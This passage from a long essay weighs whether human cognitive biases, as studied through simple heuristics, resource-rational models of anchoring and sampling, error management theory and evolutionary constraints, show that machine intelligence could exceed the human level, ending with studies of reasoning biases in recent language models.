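The number of possible orders grows very quickly as clues are added. Nine clues can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 18 clues, the most in any of the 20 data sets, in about 6 quadrillion. Todd and Gigerenzer reply that nobody needs the perfect order. Ranking clues by validity is easy, and they say searching every order would fit old data only slightly better and could make predictions about new cases worse. This is a good answer for a single rule, but it does not explain how a person acquires the right set of rules for a whole life, or notices when a familiar rule has stopped working.

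Good rules are hard to find, which makes a design gap in people more likely. Machines would face the same difficulty and would probably not find the best set either, but they could search much longer than a person can.

Success on 20 data sets also leaves many kinds of problem untested. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that simple rules would fail against opponents who respond to them, and wrote that "catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another". Hertwig and colleagues reply that other people are especially hard to predict, which should favour simple rules. The standard solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is guaranteed to be a player's best choice only if the opponent follows it too. A simple alternative is to choose the action with the highest average payoff, assuming that the opponent will act at random. But Hertwig and colleagues base their case on games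 played only once, and a liar who meets the same person every day can learn that person's rule and exploit it.

A machine could use all the same rules and test which one works best, but testing helps less when there is little data. Suppose two rules are right 71% and 68% of the time, and the machine tries them on 20 past cases. Chance typically moves each score by about 10 points, so the worse rule will often look better. With 2,000 cases, chance moves each score by only about one point. A machine that had seen thousands of similar problems could use them to choose a rule for a new one, but part of its advantage would then come from having more information, rather than from a better method.

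It can also combine the simple rule with the data. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) describes a form of regression that starts from the answer given by tallying or take-the-best and moves away from it as far as the data justify. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, turned take-the-best into a probability model that can form part of a larger one. In one simulated task, their program used it to account for biased feedback from a person who reasons this way.

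Computing power can also help to find a simple rule that people then use without a computer. Todd and Gigerenzer open with a rule for deciding whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. A doctor asks at most three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm. The statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues developed this rule, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that it was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 measurements. Todd and Gigerenzer note that building such a rule can take a lot of computation, though using it takes almost none. A doctor without the rule could have a design gap that a faster machine would help to close, but she would not need the machine once she knew the three questions.

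## Biases as the price of limited computing power

Gigerenzer's school defends simple rules mainly on the grounds that they are accurate when data are scarce. Proponents of resource rationality instead argue that human shortcuts are justified because they save thinking, even where a longer calculation would be more accurate.

Griffiths points out that psychologists are often disappointed by how many errors people make, while computer scientists admire how efficiently people solve so many kinds of problems. Both reactions make sense if people have little computing power and use it well.

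### Choosing how much to think

The standard theory of choice ranks actions by expected utility and ignores the work of finding the best one. Resource rationality ranks computations, which are the different ways of thinking a problem through. In a slightly simplified version of Griffiths's notation, a mind should choose the computation c with the highest value of:

E[u(a(c))] − cost(c)

Here a(c) is the action that the computation leads to, E[u(a(c))] is the expected utility of that action, and cost(c) is the utility lost to the time and effort the computation takes. Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. If another minute of thought would shorten the journey by 40 seconds on average, the driver should stop thinking and go.

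### Anchoring as a decision to stop early

In a demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. People then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number and adjust too little.

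Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled the adjustment with an algorithm that statisticians use when exact probabilities are too hard to calculate:

1. Start with the anchor as the estimate.
2. Consider a random change to the estimate.
3. If the new value is more probable, given what you know, adopt it. If it is half as probable, adopt it half the time, and so on.
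4. Repeat for a certain number of steps, then report the estimate.

After enough steps, the starting point no longer affects the result. The early estimates are still close to the anchor, so statisticians usually throw them away and may run the algorithm for thousands of steps. A person in a hurry has to answer much sooner.

Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, gives a formula for the average estimate after t steps:

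average estimate ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × true value

The number r, between 0 and 1, is the share of the bias that remains after each step. For example, people who don't know how long Mars takes to orbit the sun tend to start from 365 days. The true figure is 687 days, so they start 322 days too low. Suppose each step leaves 80% of the bias. The first step removes 64 days, but the tenth removes only 9. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes more than 10 days of error, the tenth is not worth taking. The table shows what happens as steps take less effort.

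| Cost of a step, in days of error | Best number of steps | Remaining bias | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 43 days | 644 days |
| 1 | 19 | 5 days | 682 days |
| 0.1 | 29 | Half a day | 686.5 days |

The bias left at the best stopping point is at most the penalty for each step divided by ln(1/r). Cutting the penalty tenfold reduces the bias about tenfold and adds only about ten steps. Lieder and colleagues found that about 10 steps or fewer were best across a wide range of penalties, which would leave a noticeable bias.

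Extra steps only bring the estimate closer to what the person's knowledge implies. The formula uses the true value because the model centres people's beliefs on it. Someone whose knowledge pointed to 500 days would end up near 500, however long they thought.

### Evidence from anchoring experiments

Lieder and colleagues first fitted the model to an experiment by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, in which 54 people answered six questions, including how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun and at what temperature vodka freezes. The model had one adjustable number, the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error. Its predictions of how far people would adjust correlated at 0.95 with how far they did, though six average answers are not much data.

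In another of Epley and Gilovich's experiments, people who had to remember eight letters while making their estimates stayed closer to their anchors than people with nothing to remember. Lieder and colleagues fitted the model to each group and estimated the relative cost of a step of thinking at 0.31 for the people remembering letters and 0.18 for the others. This difference fits the theory, because the figure should be higher when the mind is busy.

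Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) set the penalties for time and error themselves in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. People studied ten past departure times of a bus and then predicted when a passenger would board it. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost 10 points for every unit of error. In a second experiment, people first had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a suggested time. The table shows how far people moved from their starting guess towards the actual departure time.

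| Condition | No suggested time | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |

Even a perfect reasoner would have stayed below 100%, because the departure times were partly random, so the differences between conditions are more informative. As the theory predicts, people adjusted more when the penalty for errors was high and less when the penalty for taking time was high. They also predicted a longer delay after a late suggested time (12.1 minutes on average) than after an early one (10.0 minutes).

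These results show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but not that they stop at the best point. The experiments also had only two levels of each cost, and Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have switched between a quick and a careful way of estimating.

The model gives a reason for stopping early, but not for starting from a number on a wheel of fortune. A person's own rough guess would usually be closer and takes little effort. Lieder replies that in ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is above or below 50 probably has a reason for picking 50, so the number is a useful clue. This may explain why people start from numbers they are given, but the habit does not help when they have just watched the wheel spin, so it is probably a small flaw in the mind's design.

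### Deciding on very few samples

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, applied the same reasoning to choices. They proposed that people decide by sampling, or imagining possible outcomes, with more probable ones coming to mind more often. The driver might imagine the traffic once and take the tunnel because it was faster in that scenario. A more careful driver would imagine the traffic many times and choose the route that was usually faster.

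Sampling can be a waste of time. Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each choice takes one second, and each correct choice earns $1. Guessing 100 times wins $50 on average. If drawing a sample before each choice takes another second, the person has time for only 50 choices and would win only $50 even by getting every one right.

Sampling is more useful when errors have worse consequences. The next table is calculated from Vul and colleagues' formulas, assuming that a correct choice wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. Its figures are averages over choices of every difficulty, from coin tosses to near certainties.

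| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Winnings in 100 seconds, 0.2 seconds per sample | Winnings in 100 seconds, 0.01 seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | $27.78 | $33.00 |
| 3 | 70.0% | $25.00 | $38.83 |
| 9 | 72.7% | $16.23 | $41.70 |
| 25 | 74.1% | $8.02 | $38.52 |

When drawing samples is slow, a person does best by acting on a single sample. When it is 20 times faster, drawing nine samples is best, and the winnings are 50% higher. A mind that could draw unlimited samples instantly would be right 75% of the time and win $50. Vul and colleagues found that with these payoffs, a single sample is best whenever acting on a choice takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample.

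Some evidence suggests that people rely on very few samples. In 2006 Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the best possible predictions, but individual answers varied about as much as single samples would. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected that the accuracy came from averaging over many people. They could explain the data with about two samples per person, which they regarded as a different theory from Bayesian reasoning. Vul and colleagues replied that using a few samples is a sensible way to approximate Bayesian reasoning. On either view, one person's prediction is much less reliable than the median of many people's, and a machine that drew more samples from the same knowledge would predict better than one person.

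Vul and colleagues also looked at 25 experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two options, such as levers. If one lever pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%, always choosing the first wins 70% of the time. Many people instead choose the first lever about 70% of the time, as if they drew one sample before each choice, and so win only 58% of the time. People came closer to the best policy in experiments where doing so earned more money, with a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the estimated number of samples. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the stakes may not fully explain this. Limited computing power also explains this behavior poorly, because always choosing the better lever takes less thought than switching.

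Sampling may also explain why people overestimate the chance of dramatic events. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) gave the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagined outcomes only as often as they really occur would have to imagine 38 rounds to have a 99.9% chance of including the bullet at least once. It is safer to imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability multiplied by how good or bad they are. This makes decisions based on a few samples more reliable, but also makes rare disasters, such as shark attacks, seem more common than they are.

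### What a machine could gain

If biases result from limited computing power, there is little room to improve the design of human thinking, but more computing power could still improve its results. Biases would therefore still be evidence that intelligence could go above the human level, because they would show where people had too little computing power to complete their reasoning. Sotala traced some biases to this cause in 2012. A machine could do better by thinking in the same way, with each step taking less time or energy.

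The gain in accuracy from more computing power is modest in these two models. Unlimited sampling raises accuracy from 66.7% to 75%. A machine with only a person's knowledge of Mars could avoid the bias towards 365 days, but it would still be as uncertain as the person. The gain in speed could be much larger, since a machine might make the same choices in a tiny fraction of the time.

People may also seem to have a design flaw when they do not. Someone who answers a quiz question carelessly may be saving effort for something more important. An experimenter who counts only correct answers would conclude that the person could easily have done better, but trying harder might have lost them more elsewhere.

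Griffiths argues that people's limits on time, computation and communication also shape how they think. Because limited computation keeps people from planning all the way to the end, they break problems into parts, such as by setting subgoals. Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because they could not see what the moves were for. A program may choose a move because it slightly improves its chances many moves later, without serving any goal a person would recognise.

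Limited communication makes both of the other limits worse. A person killed by a tiger cannot pass on what they learned from the encounter, whereas a machine could send its data to other copies of itself. People partly make up for this through language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. A machine that far surpassed any single person in data and computing power might therefore have a smaller advantage over a whole scientific field.

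These limits constrain machines less, but machines still need hardware and time to compute. *Less is More*, a 2025 paper on natural intelligence, notes that large language models seem fast because they use a great deal of hardware in parallel, and that training them can take weeks. The paper also suggests treating the brain's tight energy budget as a design principle that favours simple, economical ways of processing information. The formula for the best computation applies to machines too, so a machine that used its resources well would also stop before its errors reached zero and would keep some smaller biases.

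### Whether the costs explain too much

Critics worry that researchers can choose the costs after seeing the errors. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe a lingering concern that "without clear constraints, everything could be explained as optimal in some form". In the Mars example, a step cost of 10 would make answers that were 43 days too low optimal, and a step cost of 1 would do the same for answers that were 5 days too low. Lieder's own description of the method includes revising the assumptions about the mind when the predictions don't fit.

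The best reply is to set the costs independently of the errors, as the bus experiments did. The higher estimated cost for people who were remembering letters also helps, because the theory predicts which group should have it. For most biases, nobody has done a comparable test. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) makes the general case for the approach, and the journal printed critics' commentaries alongside it.

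After Griffiths's 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar and fat although they know it is bad for them. Griffiths answered that he was not claiming the theory explained all such behaviour. The theory also doesn't explain the planning game with the computer tutor, where the players had enough computing power for the better strategy but hadn't found it.

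Todd and Gigerenzer object that deciding when to stop thinking also takes thought. A mind would then have to decide how much thought to give that decision, and so on in an endless regress. Bhui and colleagues conclude that some part of the system must be inflexible and that a real mind can only approximate the best use of its resources. Lieder's model avoids the regress by fixing the number of thinking steps in advance at a level that works well on average for the problems a person usually meets. People would then think too little or too much about unfamiliar problems, leaving a gap there that a better design could close.

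Philosophers also dispute whether limits on computing should change what counts as rational. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, observe that in medicine and law, people want decisions that are as good as possible, not just adequate. The argument about machines does not depend on how this dispute is settled. A patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off because the doctor used a short appointment well, and a machine that had time to get it right would be more useful.

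### Shortfalls in perception

People fall short of the best possible performance even in perception, which should be a favourable case for resource rationality because they practise seeing and hearing all day. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many experiments showing this in *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018). When one answer is more often correct or earns a larger reward, for example, people tend to favour it less than they should. They also combine clues from different senses with the wrong weights, misjudge how confident to be, and often balance speed and accuracy poorly.

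That last failure is the most awkward for resource rationality, because the theory predicts that people will strike this balance well. Defenders can reply that the experimenters left out some demands on people, such as the effort of concentrating or of changing a habit. This may be true, but unless someone measures those demands separately, critics can complain that the theory fits any result. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of how people make these decisions. Their review also makes it less likely that the design gap is close to zero, even on tasks that people have practised all their lives.

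### Problems that outgrow any computer

Extra computing power helps much less with some problems than with others. Vul and colleagues note that there are more than 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect among six variables. The number rises to about 784 billion for eight variables and more than a quadrillion for nine. If a mind had just enough computing power to check every pattern for six variables, a million times as much would let it handle eight variables but not nine. Lieder similarly notes that in everyday life, exact reasoning about hundreds of variables could take more calculations than a person can do in a lifetime.

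This growth is one of the best arguments that people must use shortcuts, and it applies to machines too. The computing gap on such problems may be enormous because its definition allows unlimited computing power, but any real machine might be able to close only a small part of it.

Machines rarely need an exact answer, and where approximation works well, a little computation often provides most of the benefit. In the sampling example, the first sample already provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, so faster hardware can add only the remaining third. On other problems, even a good approximation may be infeasible. Vul and colleagues cite work by Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij, who argue that even approximate Bayesian inference is infeasible for large problems in general. A machine could then make progress only through a better method that exploits some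 special structure in the problem, rather than through more computing power.

Better hardware should therefore help most on problems between these extremes, where further thought keeps improving the answer well after a person has to stop. Planning many moves ahead in Go seems to be one such problem. The models of anchoring and sampling do not show how many problems in science, engineering or politics are like Go in this respect.

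## What natural selection would and would not have optimised

Gigerenzer's school and the proponents of resource rationality both hold that people have good ways of reasoning. People learn some of these, and natural selection is the main reason to expect the rest to be close to the best possible. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) notes that the brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborns. An ancestor whose brain did the same work on less food would have had an advantage, so selection should have removed a lot of waste over many thousands of generations.

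Bostrom and Sandberg used this expectation to challenge anyone who wants to enhance people with drugs or genetic changes. If the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? Anyone who believes in a large design gap must answer the same question. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer: trade-offs that have changed, a difference between what selection rewards and what we value, and designs that evolution cannot reach.

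### Why evolution may have missed a better design

Trade-offs change when people live in a different environment from the one they evolved in. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by the examples one remembers. On the African savannah, someone who heard that a lion had eaten a person had probably heard about a neighbour, so it made sense to watch out for lions. An American who hears about a shark attack has probably heard about it from a news outlet, which may have picked the one such case among 300 million people, so the remembered example is a worse guide to the danger.

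Selection also favours having descendants rather than being right. The post's example is an inflated view of oneself, which may help to convince others, much as Sotala suggested in 2012. Bostrom and Sandberg discuss mathematical ability, which may be worth far more to people than it ever was for reproduction. They also warn that an improvement selection passed over probably had some drawback, and that anyone who cannot name it should be careful. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version of the argument, mentions mice that were engineered to have better memories but were also more sensitive to pain. Drawbacks that affect only reproduction don't matter for a machine, but some of the hidden drawbacks of a better memory might impair thinking.

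Finally, evolution cannot produce some designs. One reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that our bodies could not grow an erasable writing surface and a finger that secretes ink, so nobody could take notes until someone invented writing. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of silicon chips to assist the brain. Other designs are possible for living things, but evolution cannot reach them by small steps that are each immediately beneficial. People might be better off without an appendix, for instance, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection may prevent it from shrinking away.

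Yudkowsky made a related calculation in 2002. Suppose an eye needed five new parts, and a fifth of the population carried the gene for each one, independently of the others. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complicated machinery therefore has to evolve piece by piece, with each piece useful when it arrives, whereas an engineer can add all five parts at once.

Even an improvement that evolution can reach takes time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a gene that raises fitness by 0.1% needs 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. With a 10% advantage, it needs only 92 generations.

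A rule that no longer suits its surroundings is part of the design gap, because a better rule might need no more data or computing power. Silicon chips would close part of the computing gap. The three answers are therefore evidence for more than one kind of headroom, but none of them shows how much there is.

Powell and Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge wrongly assumes evolution finds the best design. Bostrom and colleagues replied that they were looking for the ways it does not. Someone who overrates evolution will reject some good improvements, but will have more reason to trust those that pass the challenge.

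### Mistakes that pay

A bias can also be useful because it helps people avoid more harmful mistakes. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) sets out error management theory, which applies when people are uncertain and one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than the other. Selection should then favour a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if it means more mistakes overall.

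In one example, a tenth of the snake-like shapes in the grass are snakes and the rest are sticks. Moving away from a stick wastes one unit of energy, while ignoring a snake can lead to a loss of up to 50 units.

| Payoff | It is a snake | It is a stick |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as a snake | 0 | −1 |
| Treat it as a stick | −50 | 0 |

The next table shows how four people would do with 100 such shapes. The numbers of mistakes made by the middle two are invented.

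| Policy | Snakes missed | False alarms | Total mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assume a stick | 10 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Assume a snake if that is more likely than not | 4 | 2 | 6 | 202 |
| Assume a snake on slight evidence | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always assume a snake | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The jumpy person in the third row makes five times as many mistakes as the most accurate person but loses less than a sixth as much. With these payoffs, moving away is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A psychologist who counted only mistakes would rank the jumpy person third out of four.

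Hearing provides some evidence for error management theory. John Neuhoff played sounds through loudspeakers that moved along cables. Listeners judged a sound that was getting louder to be closer than an equally distant one that was fading. Someone with this bias gets ready too early for whatever is approaching, which is safer than getting ready too late. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) found the same reasoning in fields from animal behaviour to international relations. Engineers also use it when they make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off for burnt toast. *Adaptive Rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) includes error management in a classification of biases meant to counter the impression that the human mind is hopelessly muddled.

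The theory can explain optimism as well as fear if we assume that missing an opportunity used to be the more harmful mistake. This makes it hard to test, because nobody can measure how harmful a mistake was 100,000 years ago.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, found a more basic problem, which is that caution does not require a false belief. Someone who correctly believes that a shape has a 5% chance of being a snake should still move away. In their example, the actor George Clooney will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she will welcome it. He knows that the true figure is 2%, so he approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98% of the time without believing anything untrue. They argue that false beliefs are adaptive only if something prevents people from forming accurate ones.

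Johnson and colleagues suggest why natural selection might have produced biases. People often lack good statistics about risks, and weighing several factors takes effort. A built-in bias may also have worked faster, used less energy, or been easier to evolve from existing parts of the brain.

If this is right, a machine with fewer such limits could estimate the danger separately from the harm a mistake would do. This would help when the stakes changed. At a zoo, with the snake behind glass, the machine would need to revise only one number, the harm that ignoring a snake would do. A person with a built-in bias might still jump. Under the theory, many human errors are therefore sensible for a brain, but this does not show that a better design is impossible.

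### Is the mind a clumsy assembly?

The psychologist Gary Marcus took a less charitable view of the mind in his book *Kluge* (2008). A kluge is a clumsy solution that works surprisingly well. Marcus compared the mind to the human spine, which suits an animal that walks on four legs. He argued that evolution kept adding to what was already there, and so put a newer system for careful thought on top of an older one for quick reactions. He contrasted human memory with computer memory, in which every item has an address that lets the machine go straight to it. People have to rely on cues and often cannot recall things they know. Marcus thought addressed memory would have been "terrifically useful" to us, but that it never evolved.

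*Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a 2026 review, objects that Marcus is too quick to treat an error as evidence of a kluge. An apparent flaw could be an adaptation, a trade-off for some other ability, or a good strategy in the wrong environment. For example, Marcus treats men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest as a kluge, while error management theory explains it as a bias toward the mistake that does less harm to reproduction. The review also notes that several of the psychology experiments in the book have since failed to replicate.

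The reviewer mainly objects that Marcus compares the mind with perfection and leaves out perfection's drawbacks. A perfect memory needs storage and takes time to search, and it may even make learning harder. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman tried to teach grammatical relationships to a neural network, a program that learns from examples. With a large memory, it failed to pick up the main ideas. When he made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually increased its memory, it learned them.

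This is a fair criticism, and it applies to any argument that takes a flawless reasoner as the standard. It shows that Marcus needed to compare the mind with something an engineer could build, but not that the mind is well put together. Notebooks and search engines are modest examples of what can be built, and people constantly use them to look up what they would otherwise forget. This suggests that a more reliable memory is worth having if it does not have to fit inside a skull. Yudkowsky, who also stressed the limits of evolution, thought that in practice people who look for a feature's purpose usually turn out to be right.

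### Old rules in a new environment

A rule that is ecologically rational in one environment may not be in the next. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm*, imagine an engineer who designs robots to live on a distant planet. She might give them very simple rules, but she would use ordinary statistics to choose rules that suited the planet. They think natural selection did the engineer's job for people. Robots moved to another planet might need different rules.

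The designers of a machine could choose its rules to suit the world as it is now. They might well choose more complicated ones, because simple rules lose their advantage as data improve, and a machine can learn from the records of millions of people, whereas a hunter-gatherer learned mostly from personal experience and a small group.

This argument has limits, because people can learn which clues to trust, so many of their rules can adapt as the world changes. Take-the-best did well on modern subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates, for which people did not evolve specific rules. Habits are more likely to be out of date when experience seldom corrects them, as with the fear of sharks in someone who has never met one.

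Readers of Sotala's post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* disagreed about how much the environment has changed. One suspected that many people overstate the difference. Another thought the biggest changes were the number of people we deal with and the amount of symbolic information we receive. Others replied that people built much of the modern world to suit their own minds. Writing, for example, uses abilities that evolved for speech. Humans have also had some time to adapt genetically. Over the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, selection has spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood, though only about 35% of adults have it.

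How well natural selection optimised human thinking seems to depend on the task. Reading a friend's mood is probably much the same problem now as it was for our ancestors. But Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers apparently needed to count only to five or ten, and that watching for predators used to matter more than concentrating on a page for hours. A band of 50 people could not run a medical trial with 1,000 subjects. One reader of the LessWrong post on evolution commented that very few of our ancestors died because they got a numerical probability wrong.

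The mismatch is therefore likely to be greatest in science, engineering and long-range planning, which are among the tasks covered by premise 4 of the argument from biases. Selection could have improved people's ability at these tasks only indirectly, so there is little reason to expect people to be near the best possible at them.

Culture could have made up for some of this, since ideas can spread much faster than genes. Schools teach arithmetic and statistics, which nobody is born knowing. But readers of the same post doubted that culture had fully compensated. One argued that until about 200 years ago, societies had more use for obedience and unity than for people who reasoned well on their own.

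### The first species past the threshold

Yudkowsky's argument from coincidence, which does not depend on biases, is that the first species on Earth to build a technological civilisation is unlikely to be exactly at the limit of intelligence. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that we are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could have built one, and that we filled this role because we got there first.

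Culture changes much faster than genes do, so a species that becomes just clever enough to farm and write may invent computers before evolution can make it much cleverer. Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, or about 400 generations. By the arithmetic behind Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a gene would need an advantage of about 2.3% to spread from 0.01% of the population to half of it in that time, and they report that selection in nature is usually weak.

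Yudkowsky added that our ancestors acquired various abilities that were useful for reasons other than general intelligence, until evolution happened on a combination that could reason about almost anything. He thought this was too recent for the rest of the mind to have adapted to it.

This argument supports the claim that people are below the limit of intelligence better than a list of biases does, because it would hold even if every bias were harmless. But it does not show how far below the limit they are. If further gains in intelligence become very difficult just above the human level, it would be no coincidence if the first species to build a civilisation were near the limit. Human brains may also have stopped growing because larger ones would have needed too much food or made birth too dangerous. People might then be close to the limit for an animal like us, which would leave open how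 intelligent a machine could be.

### Trade-offs and the bodies that impose them

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubted that anyone had shown the limit of intelligence to be above the human level. He argued that intelligence is a collection of many abilities with no single scale. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He thought that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each task. Since no physical quantity is infinite, he saw no reason to think that intelligence could grow forever. He asked why humans could not already be at the maximum, or just below it.

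Intelligence can have a limit that is far above the human level, just as nothing can go faster than light but cars easily outrun people. Kelly's point about specialists is stronger, but he denied only that any single machine would do everything better than us. He accepted that machines would surpass us in many abilities, which would be enough for the large gains on many tasks that premise 4 requires.

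The neuroscientist Erik Hoel generalised the point about trade-offs, arguing that improving a mind at some problems makes it worse at others. He based this principle loosely on the "no free lunch" theorem about performance averaged over all possible problems. According to *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both writers, his evidence was that some savants have one extraordinary ability and serious difficulties with other things. Hoel also compared a general superintelligence to an organism that could outdo every other organism in every environment, which biology has never produced.

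One reply to Hoel is that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and that some savants have no obvious weakness. Humanity as a whole also comes fairly close to Hoel's impossible organism. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, may survive disasters that we would not, but people can clear a square kilometre of land of tardigrades, which have no such power over people.

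The correlation between people's cognitive abilities is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems. Expensive cars tend to be both faster and more comfortable than cheap ones, but an engineer with a fixed budget still has to choose between speed and comfort. Similarly, some people may be better at many things because their brains are healthier or larger, while every brain of a given size still faces trade-offs.

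The author argues more convincingly that many of these trade-offs come from having a body. Muehlhauser had already mentioned the birth canal and slow neurons. A larger brain also needs more energy, gets hotter and has to send its signals further. Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but ours are already close to the size below which they would fire at random. Other trade-offs are social, since being liked may have helped a person survive more than being right.

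A machine can escape some of these trade-offs by using more hardware, and others by giving up abilities it does not need. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people might benefit from better abstract reasoning even if it left less of the brain for smell or for planning movements. A machine that only did mathematics would not need a sense of smell. A machine might also change its settings for each task, such as by favouring memory for one and creativity for another, which people can do only to a small extent.

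Other limits have nothing to do with biology, as the reply acknowledges. A reader with a background in statistics pointed out that sorting a list by comparing its items takes a certain minimum number of steps, whatever the program, and that a fixed set of noisy data contains a limited amount of information. Kelly similarly argued that physicists who were 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and that a biologist of any intelligence has to wait for cells to grow. A machine could choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it would still have to wait for the results.

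## Do highly capable AI systems reason without biases?

Premise 3 of the argument from biases is that a mind built differently from ours could avoid human errors without needing too many resources. Researchers can now test this premise by giving AI systems the problems that psychologists use to study human biases.

The 2011 chapter *Plenty of Room Above Us* predicted that designers would build good reasoning in from the ground up, with networks that approximate Bayes' rule. The most capable systems of 2026 are instead language models, and nobody programs Bayes' rule into them. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people (pretraining). They then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people like or that prove correct (fine-tuning). The pretraining text includes textbooks that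 explain Bayes' rule but also much writing by people who neglect base rates, so it was hard to predict which would have more influence.

### The classic problems

In a 2023 study by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, OpenAI's GPT-3 made the same mistake about Linda as most students. That year Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT largely avoided the errors earlier models made on cognitive reflection questions, which have a tempting wrong answer. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. But according to a 2024 study that *CogBias* (2026) cites, GPT-4 neglected base rates and made conjunction errors about as often as people did.

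*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on 16 classic questions. Ten concerned beliefs, such as how to update a probability. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of these right, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got all ten. The other six concerned preferences, and on these the more advanced models tended to give the typical human answer more often, even though it breaks the rules of expected utility. Claude 2 gave that answer to one of the six, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave it to four.

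A pair of preference questions gives an example. In the first, someone receives $1,000 and can either add a sure $500 or take an even chance of adding $1,000. Most people take the sure amount. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and must either give up $500 or take an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people now gamble, although both questions offer the same final amounts, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

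A more recent paper, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), compares GPT-5 directly with people. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 Americans estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states and combinations of states. The researchers put the same 78 questions to GPT-5 once for each person. They told it to take on that person's age, gender, education and home state, to give first impressions, and to answer as if nobody knew the result.

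People rated a combination of events, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri, as more probable than one of its parts in 58.5% of their judgements, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. People rated the combination above both parts in about a fifth of their judgements, compared with about one in 1,000 for GPT-5. Any excess counted as an error, however small, so some of the human errors may be careless inconsistency rather than a bias.

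GPT-5 was also more consistent about single states. The chances it gave Biden and Trump of winning the same state almost always added up to 100%, while people's totals were off by 25 points on average. This comparison slightly favours GPT-5, because people had to remember their earlier answers, while GPT-5 could see its last seven. The six single-state questions came first, so it could see all its earlier answers to them.

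Base rates no longer seem to be a problem for AI systems either, at least when a question states the numbers clearly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote new scenarios with the structure of the medical test problem. In half of them, the test detected 90% of true cases and gave a false alarm for 10% of the rest. The correct answer is 8.3% if the base rate is 1%, 50% if it is 10%, and 79.4% if it is 30%. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all came very close to the correct answers, as did Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on a home computer.

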